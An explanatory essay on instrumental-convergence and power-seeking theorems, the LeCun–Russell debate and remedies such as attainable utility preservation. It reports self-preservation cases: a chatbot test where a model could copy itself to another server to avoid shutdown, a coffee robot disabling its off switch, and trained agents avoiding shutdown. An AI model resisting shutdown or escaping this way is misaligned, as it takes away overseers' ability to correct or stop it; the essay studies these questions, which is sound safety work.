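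An agent goes left only if *d* is its favourite. Each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, so three quarters of the agents go right. None of them has a direct preference for options. An agent that goes right for *b* wouldn't give up anything to keep *a* and *c* available, and an agent that most wants *d* would give something up to go left.

If every agent also got a bonus of 0.1 for each extra option, about 90 per cent would go right. But 90 per cent of ordinary goal agents would also go right if only one in ten favoured *d*. An observer can therefore treat the share that goes right as evidence of a bonus only if they already know how common each goal is.

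### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as follows, where γ is the discount rate:

POWER of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of (optimal value of the state − reward of the state)

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over reward functions and draw one.
2. Find the state's optimal value for that reward function.
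3. Subtract the state's own reward, which the agent gets for being there whatever it does next.
4. Do this for every reward function and average the results, weighted by probability.
5. Multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. Discounted visits from the next step onwards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so this turns a total over the whole future into a reward per step.

If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent stays in its final outcome, the state behind the right door gives the agent the best of three random draws, which averages 3/4. The state behind the left door gives it a single draw, which averages 1/2. These averages are the two states' POWER at any discount rate between 0 and 1. The share of agents that go right is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence. Another distribution of rewards would change the POWER but not the share, as long as it treated all four outcomes alike and produced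 no ties.

POWER also depends on how well an agent can use an option. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but must return after each visit. As the discount rate approaches 1, the POWER of this state approaches 7/12 (about 0.58), which is more than the 1/2 of a dead end but less than the 2/3 of a free choice between two final states.

The definition assumes that the agent can find its best course of action. Some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that someone buying a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, there are five possible final outcomes, two of which can be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of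 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent learns to reach the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. The agent gains power by learning, even though the options in its environment stay the same.

### Copies, swaps and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues compare two states by checking whether one *contains a copy* of the other. They list the patterns of visits the agent could produce from the smaller state, then swap the names of some states in pairs. If all the renamed patterns are also possible from the larger state, the larger state contains a copy of the smaller one. In the example with four outcomes, swapping *d* with *a*, and the state behind the left door with the one behind the right door, turns "go left and stay in *d*" into "go right and stay in *a*". The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side,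 and it also leads to *b* and *c*.

The timing has to match too. If *a*, *b* and *c* were all one step further away than *d*, no renaming would turn the left-hand pattern into a right-hand one for an agent that discounts future reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries this comparison requires are hard to satisfy.

Their use of "most" relies on the same kind of swap. Suppose an agent is so patient that only final outcomes matter to it, and the four outcomes have rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards. The reward of 10 is behind the right door in 18 of them and behind the left door in 6. Turner and colleagues call a full set of rearrangements an *orbit*. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many rearrangements as the opposite comparison is.

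The proof pairs up rearrangements. Whenever *d* has the highest reward, swapping the rewards of *d* and *a* makes the right side better. Different starting points lead to different results, so the rearrangements that favour the left can never outnumber those that favour the right. Turner and colleagues use this argument to prove two main results, which also cover rearrangements of whole distributions of rewards:

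- If one state contains a copy of another, it has at least as much POWER under most distributions.
- If the futures open after one action contain a copy of those open after another, the action with more futures is at least as likely to be optimal under most distributions. This requires that the agent can reach the futures on each side only by choosing that side first.

If the larger side has an extra option that is best for some reward function, the reverse comparisons fail, so the tendency is more than a tie.

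Another of their theorems covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, only where they end up matters, not how they get there. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends up in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. This is the same argument as the one about the four outcomes, with death in place of *d*.

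Leading to more POWER does not by definition make an action optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. A variant of the doors example gives the same figures. Suppose the left door leads straight to *a* and *b*, the right door leads by a longer route to *a*, *b* and *c*, and only these outcomes carry rewards. Agents that discount very slightly will go left if their favourite is *a* or *b*, because the right door takes longer to get there.

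The claim about "most" rearrangements also weights them all equally. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turning a count of rearrangements into a probability about real systems requires a further assumption about where those systems' goals come from.

### Whose uncertainty POWER describes

POWER is a form of expected indirect utility in which reward functions replace the subjective states in Kreps's representation. An agent that expected to learn its reward function only after choosing a door would compare the doors by their POWER.

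But the agents in these theorems already know their reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe the distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", so any doubt belongs to the observer. Three agents at the doors to the four outcomes show the difference:

| Agent | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will learn its goal after choosing a door | 0.5 | 0.75 | Right, and would pay up to 0.25 |
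| Knows that *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are worth 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Right, and would pay up to 0.2 |
| Knows that they are worth 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Left, and would pay up to 0.3 |

The agent in the top row always goes right, while a quarter of the goal agents go left. Removing *a* and *c* would cut the right side's value by a third for the agent that doesn't know its goal, but the goal agent in the middle row would lose nothing.

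A goal agent goes right because of one outcome, and the average of 0.75 plays no part in its decision. It is therefore a mistake to say that an agent goes right because the right side has more POWER, since this treats the observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal as the agent's own.

The theorems hold even when there is no uncertainty. If the distribution contains only the original goal agent's reward function, the POWER of each state equals its value to that agent, which is 10 for the hall and 6 for the room.

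A programmer could also make POWER itself an agent's objective, which would give the agent a direct preference for options. The agent would go right and, if it could wait there, would never take an outcome, because taking one would reduce its POWER to 0.5. Turner and colleagues prove nothing about how common such agents are.

### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney reaches similar conclusions without assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He compares positions in a decision tree by the lotteries an agent could obtain from each. His *random agent* maximises expected utility and tosses a coin when two options tie. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utility functions, and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. He assumes nothing else about the distribution, so the utilities of different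 outcomes need not be independent.

He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

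Tarsney studies four ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another:

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to vary it in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping the names of outcomes | Weak |
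| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping the names of outcomes | Strict |

The original room and hall are an example of inclusion, because *a* is available in both. If no two outcomes are equally good, a random agent enters the hall with probability 5/6, because it tosses a coin only when *a* is its favourite. In that case it would risk nothing by entering the hall.

For an example of interiority, suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are the only possible outcomes. In the room, a machine now picks one of the three with equal probability, while in the hall the agent can still choose freely. The room is worth 6.33 to the original goal agent, and the hall 10. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes prefers the hall, because its best outcome is worth more than the average of the three.

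The general proof works the same way. The agent's favourite lottery in the less powerful position lies in the interior of the larger set of lotteries available in the more powerful one. The larger set therefore also contains a slightly different lottery that moves some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent strictly prefers that lottery, so the more powerful position is worth more to it.

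Tarsney shows that, because of this gain, every agent with a non-constant goal will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the more powerful position. With the machine in the room, every agent would enter the hall if the risk of getting its worst outcome were below one in three. The original goal agent would accept a risk of up to about 52 per cent.

Tarsney suggests that more familiar goals fit these relations, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent can influence nothing, so it has only one lottery available. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival leaves it at least as powerful as destruction would. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money or computing power may improve an agent's chances of achieving whichever outcome it aims for. But real choices usually close off some possibilities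 while opening others, so inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly.

Permuted inclusion covers many more cases, including the choice between *d* and the other three outcomes. It guarantees only weak convergence, because an extra lottery may be useful only to agents that would have chosen that side anyway. In Tarsney's example, the left side offers one lottery and the right side offers two:

| Lottery | Chance of *a* | Chance of *b* | Chance of *c* |
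|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Right, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Right, other lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping *a* and *b* turns the left-hand lottery into one of those on the right, so the right side is more powerful in the permuted sense. But agents go left if they prefer *a* to *b* and right if they prefer *b* to *a*, so half go each way. The extra lottery changes no agent's choice, because it makes the right side better only for agents that prefer *b*, and they would go right without it.

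### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions can be instrumentally convergent, even weakly. With four outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- **Removing an outcome.** The agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3.
- **Favouring an outcome.** The agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the other three with probability 1/6.

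An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Removing the bad outcome is worth 1 to it, while favouring a good one is worth 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Removing one of those three is worth 1/3 to it, while favouring the good one is worth 1/2. Either type could make up nearly the whole population without any outcome being more popular than the others, so treating all outcomes alike does not settle which position most agents will choose.

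A measure such as POWER can compare the two positions only for a given distribution. If the four values are independent and uniform, both positions are worth exactly 0.6 on average. Removing an outcome would be worth more if more agents in the population were easy to please, and less if more were hard to please.

This problem disappears when an agent could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to an expected utility maximiser. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. Tarsney argues that the theorems will help predict what future AI agents do if those agents have a good chance of gaining such power. The theorems will be less useful if the agents operate among many others, none of which can come close to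 absolute power.

A goal agent that can already get its favourite outcome for certain would not give up anything to gain absolute power. Tarsney notes that agents may not be tempted by power if their prospects are already very good or if pursuing it would require too great a sacrifice.

His framework leaves out agents that directly like or dislike power. He says that a dislike of power could stop an agent from seeking it even when seeking it would maximise expected utility, so no goal would be absolutely convergent if such preferences were possible. If we are equally ignorant about both preferences, he thinks a dislike is no more likely than a liking, so the weaker grades of convergence might still hold. He leaves a full treatment to later work.

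### Gallow's random desires

Tarsney was responding in part to two sceptical philosophers, David Thorstad and Gallow. Thorstad had argued that the reinforcement learning theorems do little to support fears of catastrophe. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines which choices become more likely when an agent's desires are random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world might be. The numbers are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average.

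Gallow lets the description of the world include which action Sia took. Getting *a* in the room and getting *a* in the hall are then different outcomes, and Sia may value them differently. In the original choice, the room now offers one outcome and the hall offers three others, so if all four values come from the same distribution, Sia enters the hall with probability 3/4 instead of 5/6. Under this description, positions reached by different actions never share a lottery, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them.

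When Sia makes a single choice between two actions, with no later choices, she is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Among three or more actions, Sia is more likely to choose one with predictable results, if her desires follow a normal distribution. An action that could lead to many different outcomes has an expected utility that averages many random numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle and is less often the highest.
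- **Preserving desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose *a* or *b*, or change them so that she will certainly choose *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes and changing them gives her only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.
- **Having more choices later.** Sia tends to choose actions that lead to further choices, because the best of many outcomes is likely to beat the best of a few.

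The first bias can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, the three actions have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen.

The bias towards more choices varies a great deal in size, and he gives no general figure for it. In one of his examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait for the next. If there were ten prizes, with independent values from the same distribution, she would take the first only one time in ten. The bias is much smaller when the sets of outcomes being compared are close in size. Under the same assumptions, she would choose three outcomes over two others 60 per cent of the time, and ten over nine others only about 53 per cent of the time.

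Costs reduce the bias further. In the population facing the doors to four outcomes, a fee of 0.25 for the right door would lower the share that goes right from 75 per cent to about 50. So the high value of a position does not by itself show that an agent will try to reach it. Gallow, for example, says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

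The bias towards later choices can also lead Sia to risk her life. Gallow imagines that she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, then, all else equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing.

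### What changes for trained agents

Real AI systems do not usually find the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function or a training reward, and produces a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* towards a set of outcomes if, whenever it would choose something outside the set, rearranging the setting can switch its choice to something inside it.

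They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. The endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits does in the other four. In general, if each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged in *n* ways that favour the larger set, and no two rearrangements coincide, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set. Here *n* is 2, so at least two thirds of the settings keep Pac-Man alive.

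Retargetability is such a weak condition that a procedure can meet it without having a goal. One of Turner and Tadepalli's example procedures takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. Five of the six numbers lead to survival, though the procedure doesn't compare the outcomes or assign any value to being alive. A procedure that always chose the ghost would not be retargetable.

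The result also depends on what counts as an option. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves, including climbing down a ladder. If the settings reward the moves themselves, at least four fifths of the settings favour a move other than the ladder. But if every other move would kill the player and the settings instead reward later results, most settings favour the ladder, because the player can reach far more results by staying alive.

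Turner and Tadepalli argue that a learning system's retargetability depends on its ability. An older learning algorithm, DQN, explored too poorly to leave the game's first room, so no rearrangement of its rewards could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, and they think rewards could direct it to many more results. They speculate that advanced training methods will be more retargetable still, and that most reward settings would then produce agents that seek power. Their theorem does not establish this conjecture.

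Training also makes some goals more likely than others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that fit what the agent did in training, which they call the *training-compatible goal set*. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

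Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume it can't return from there to any state it visited in training. The rewards of the states ahead therefore had no effect on its training, and swapping them gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes it better to carry on, because the agent now collects the higher reward repeatedly instead of once. If there are *n* such states and the agent gives enough weight to the future, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each set of rearrangements lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states, this is again three quarters.

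To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training gives the agent a goal picked at random from the compatible set. They would like others to relax these and other simplifying assumptions, including a finite environment and rewards that are never negative. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can't reach any training state, because training then places no limits on the rewards that decide the new choice. If the agent could return to familiar states, some of the swaps might no longer fit its training.

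The compatible set may include goals that give extra reward to states with many exits. The theorem doesn't rule out such goals or show how common they are, because its majority result comes from swapping the reward for shutdown with other rewards, regardless of why an agent wants to reach future states.

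## Where arguments about option-seeking AI go wrong

The theorems are about large collections of agents, but most people want to know what one particular AI system will do. An alarming argument gets there in four steps:

1. Most goals favour states with more options.
2. So this AI system will probably go to such states.
3. So it values having options.
4. So it will seek options everywhere and without limit.

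The prediction in step 2 is good if the system's goal is drawn at random from the goals in step 1. In the example with doors to four outcomes, three quarters of the agents went right because each outcome was equally likely to be an agent's favourite. Someone who knew that the designers had chosen an agent that wanted *d* would predict that it would go left.

Step 3 turns a fact about many goals into a motive of one agent, and it can mean two things. It may mean that the system assigns a high value to states with many options. A system that plans its way to those states probably does, but step 4 doesn't follow. The goal agent values the hall at 10 and still takes the corridor when that is the quicker way to *b*. Or step 3 may mean that the system's objective rewards having options. Step 4 is then more plausible, but the first two steps don't support step 3, because they would be just as true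 if every agent were a goal agent. The argument seems to work only if one accepts step 3 in the first sense and then uses it in the second.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used both readings in describing a test of a chatbot. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), researchers instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then showed it a company email saying that it would be shut down because the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". When the magazine asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered that an intelligent agent able to create subgoals would see the need to survive. The second explanation fits the test better, since the chatbot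 could carry out its task only if it kept running. But it describes survival as a means to a goal, while people usually also value survival for its own sake.

Some versions of the argument skip to the last step. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes one, apparently without endorsing it, in which a tendency to maximise power leads capable AI systems to "seize control of the whole world and its resources" (quoted in Lockwood's notes on the essay).

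The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar worry without making the mistake in step 3. Sharadin reconstructs his reasoning in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. An agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. The argument doesn't require the agent to want resources for their own sake. Sharadin argues that the second premise fails on both accounts of "promoting a goal" that he considers. Even if the premise is true, other reasons can outweigh a reason to acquire resources.

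### "Nobody built it in"

The reassuring argument also has four steps:

1. People want survival and power because evolution gave them those drives.
2. AI systems did not evolve, and nobody has built such drives into them.
3. So an AI system doesn't want survival or power for its own sake.
4. So it will not seek them.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, states in its subtitle that AI never needed to evolve, so it has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate. Boudry (2026) makes a similar case in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*. A summary published by Human Progress adds that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions of their own.

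Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because the goal agent enters the hall even though it has no drive to keep its options open. The mistake is to infer that an agent won't seek options if it doesn't want them for their own sake. The alarming argument makes the reverse mistake of inferring that an agent wants options for their own sake because it seeks them. Both arguments depend on the assumption that the behaviour and the motive always go together.

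Step 3 is not secure either. Turner notes that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it doesn't follow that nothing else can. Training might produce one too.

### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook in September 2019, and researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described a Markov decision process in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot will press the button with "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee".

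Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human will switch the robot off before it arrives. Leaving the human alone is worth 9.9, while pressing a button that prevents the switch-off is worth 10, so the robot presses the button to gain 0.1. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and it refutes the inference that a robot with no built-in drive to behave this way won't do so.

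LeCun's replies mostly addressed two other questions, how strong the incentive is and whether designers can remove it. He correctly pointed out that the robot's incentive to stay on ends once it has delivered the coffee. But another commenter, Elliot Olds, had given the example of an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and that task is never complete.

He also wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.1 for harming the human would stop the robot. But if the chance of being switched off were 50 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 5, and to work at every probability it would have to be at least 10, the full value of the coffee. If a robot can always achieve more of its goal, as with making money, no fixed penalty is certain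 to be enough.

LeCun's third claim was that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired ones. This is partly right, because staying on can never be worth more to the robot than the coffee, whereas a designer could make a built-in survival bonus as large as they liked. But an instrumental subgoal can be nearly as strong as the goal it serves. If the robot has a 90 per cent chance of being switched off, disabling the off button is worth 90 per cent as much as the coffee. LeCun's evidence was that orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate. That may only show that an animal living alone has little to gain from dominating others.

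Zador asked why attacking the human would be the best plan, since other people might retaliate. If pressing the button brought a 2 per cent chance that someone else would stop the robot, pressing it would be worth only 9.8, and the robot would leave the human alone. Russell answered that this changed the example, and compared it to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right about his example, but as Zador pointed out, we can't learn from it what a robot would do where attacking people is dangerous. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

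The two sides then argued about whether people can choose good objectives. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving such problems, and that Russell was not.

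Turner later criticised the debate on his website, TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but thought everyone should instead have debated how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, or to result from training, given a fixed environment and their beliefs about the AI's objective. An example with one robot and one button can show that this probability isn't zero, but not what it is.

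### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence contains an inference that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits into two claims:

- **Goal realisation.** Certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He identifies a third claim, *catastrophic goal pursuit*, that agents would pursue things like money far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Many people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly any try to take over the world. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe depends on this third claim, while people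 who defend that case mostly argue for the first, that such things are useful.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds the same shift in meaning in the word "incentivised". Saying that an AI system will be incentivised to gain power can mean that power would be useful to it, or that it would be rational for it to go and get power. The first is easy to establish but doesn't help much in predicting behaviour. If power just means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, but so are free birthday candles. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way, because that would delay the milk.

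One reply is that Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his other values count against robbing it. An agent without those values would consider only the practical downsides, such as the risk of getting caught, and that risk might be small for a very capable agent. Gallow warns against assuming that downsides shrink as intelligence rises, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the assumption is a guess about the agent's desires. The warning applies equally to the assumption that harming people would be a downside for the agent. The disagreement is therefore about which values AI systems will have.

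Thorstad accepts that designers will get some of these values wrong. But a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. The catastrophic claim holds only if a system gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so much that this weight hardly matters. He doubts that systems with a broad understanding of morality will go that far wrong. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a bad plan when someone described one, but it is weaker evidence about which plans such a system would choose when acting on its own over a long task.

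Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that any agent that treats its goal as settled has something to lose if people can override it, unless achieving the goal depends on those people's welfare. The argument applies even to harmless goals, such as the coffee robot's. But Clark concedes that it shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and so does not predict what an agent will do.

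### Dreamland

Thorstad separately objects to counting the goals that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so few goals rank it first. Thorstad replaces it with *Dreamland*, a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

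In the example with doors to four outcomes, a quarter of the agents go left. If we replace *d* with nine different dreams, an agent that goes left can choose among them. When the values of all twelve outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, 9/12 of the agents go left.

Thorstad thinks that defenders of the theorem must either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland or say that a sensible agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. The first option implies that there is an easy way to make AI harmless, and the second means that defenders can no longer infer much from the number of states. An agent that gives all the dreams the same value treats Dreamland as a single outcome, and only a quarter of such agents would enter it.

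The second answer seems right, and it weakens the counting argument. How many goals favour staying on depends on which differences between states are likely to matter for a goal, and the theorem doesn't address that. But Russell's argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on counting states. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee gains nothing from counting sheep, however many kinds there are, so it has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown. People mostly build AI systems to do things in the outside world, so many of those systems may have the same reason to avoid both.

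### Why permuted goals do not move an agent

Thorstad calls the rearranged values in the theorems *motivationally inert*. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3, the best states in one room at 2 and the best in another room at 1, so it will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would give an agent that prefers the second room, but the original agent acts on the values it has.

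He considers the most natural argument for why the rearrangements matter, which is that the agent was lucky. If its training had gone slightly differently, it could easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values, most of which favour staying on. He replies with an example in which he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four actions, 18 rank a crime first, but it doesn't follow that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing did not pick his values at random, so adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making him more dangerous.

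This refutes the claim that the number of rearrangements gives an agent a reason to do anything, but it doesn't refute every prediction based on many goals. An insurer's tables don't cause any driver to crash, but they are useful for setting premiums as long as new drivers resemble the ones in the tables. Similarly, a developer who can't tell what goal a system has learned needs to know how often training produces each kind of goal. Krakovna and Kramar try to improve this estimate by considering only goals that fit the training, but they still have to assume that training picks among those goals at random. Thorstad's example suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong, but we would also need evidence that an AI system has had the equivalent of a good upbringing.

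### When the motive matters

Someone standing next to the coffee robot does not need to know why it might press the button, and neither does someone predicting a single choice in which extra options are useful and require no sacrifice. The motive matters when someone is predicting many choices, behaviour in new circumstances, or the effect of trying to change the behaviour.

Suppose an AI system has a task worth 10 and can buy servers to help with it. One server gives it a 90 per cent chance of success, two give 99 per cent, three give 99.9 per cent, and so on. If servers are useful only for the task, the first is worth 9, the second 0.9, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.009, so at a price of 0.05 each the system buys three. A second system has the same task but also gets a bonus of 0.1 for every server it owns, so at the same price it keeps buying servers indefinitely.

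If servers are free, both systems keep taking them. The first gains less from each additional server, but it always gains something. A system that wants options only as a means can therefore behave as if it wanted them without limit, as long as acquiring them doesn't set back its goal. Harm to other people deters the system only if its goal gives that harm some weight or if people can penalize the system for it.

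| | Options as a means | Options as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Price it will pay | No more than the options add to its prospects of achieving its goal | Something extra, even for options it will never use |
| Stopping point | When another option adds less than it costs | When the bonus for another option is less than its cost, which may never happen |
| Reaction to a new goal | Drops options that the new goal doesn't need | Keeps them |
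| Willingness to commit | Commits once waiting no longer helps | May wait forever if the bonus continues at every step |
| Remedy | Secure the goal in another way, or raise the price | Remove the bonus from the objective, or raise the price above it |

The left-hand column has exceptions. An agent that is uncertain about its goal will spend resources on options it may never use. An agent with an endless goal may never stop acquiring resources either. For example, if each new server calculated further digits of pi that a system valued at 0.3, the system would keep buying servers at 0.05 each, even with no bonus. Endless acquisition is therefore poor evidence of a direct preference for options.

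### Which remedy works

If the designers guarantee that the task will succeed, the first system doesn't need servers and buys none, but the second still buys them for the bonus. If success isn't guaranteed, deleting the bonus makes the second system identical to the first, which still buys three. Raising the price to 0.2 makes both systems stop after two servers. A designer who doesn't know why a system buys servers should therefore start by raising the price, although a price high enough to limit these two wouldn't stop the system that calculates pi.

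Russell's preferred remedy is to make the system uncertain about its objective. Clark notes that this can reverse the incentive to avoid being overridden. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 2. If the owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off when the plan is bad, leaving the switch alone is worth 6, so the robot would give up as much as 4 to keep the switch working. This depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner used the switch at random half the time, leaving it alone would be worth only 1, so the robot would do better to disable it.

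Another method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises the system for changing its own options. Turner explains it in an interview on the podcast AXRP. The designers give the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and penalise each action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In the first experiments, these other goals were random reward functions. In one task, the agent could reach its target by pushing a box into a corner, where it would stay permanently stuck, or by taking a slightly longer path around the box. The penalty gives the agent a reason to take the longer path, because once the box is stuck, the agent can no longer achieve goals that involve moving it.

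The penalty would also affect the coffee robot. Suppose each of the other goals is worth 10 if the robot keeps running and 0 if it doesn't. At a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, pressing the button raises its ability to achieve them by 0.1. It gains the same amount in coffee, so any weight above 1 on the penalty makes pressing the button a bad choice. A fixed penalty would have to be set higher if the chance of being switched off were higher, but this penalty grows in proportion to the gain, so the same weight still works at 50 per cent.

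With this remedy, designers give the system a direct concern with its own option set to stop it gaining options, which can have odd effects. In one test, an agent with nothing to gain stands by a conveyor belt while sushi moves towards the end and falls off. Turner thinks that an agent whose default was to maintain its power would stop the sushi from falling, since the fall closes off some possibilities. He also has doubts about using the method for very powerful systems. Even if it worked, competing companies would be tempted to allow their systems a little more impact each time.

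### Can training turn a means into an end?

Training may blur the distinction between the two motives. A system that seeks options because they help with its tasks might come to seek them even when they don't.

In the best-known example, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained a simple agent in 2022 to open chests with keys. As Thorstad describes it, the agent developed the goal of collecting keys as well as opening chests. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. If the only goal is to open chests, a key is useless without a chest to use it on, so this agent had begun to treat a means as an end. It resembles the planner that stores "places with many options are good" and keeps using the rule where it no longer holds.

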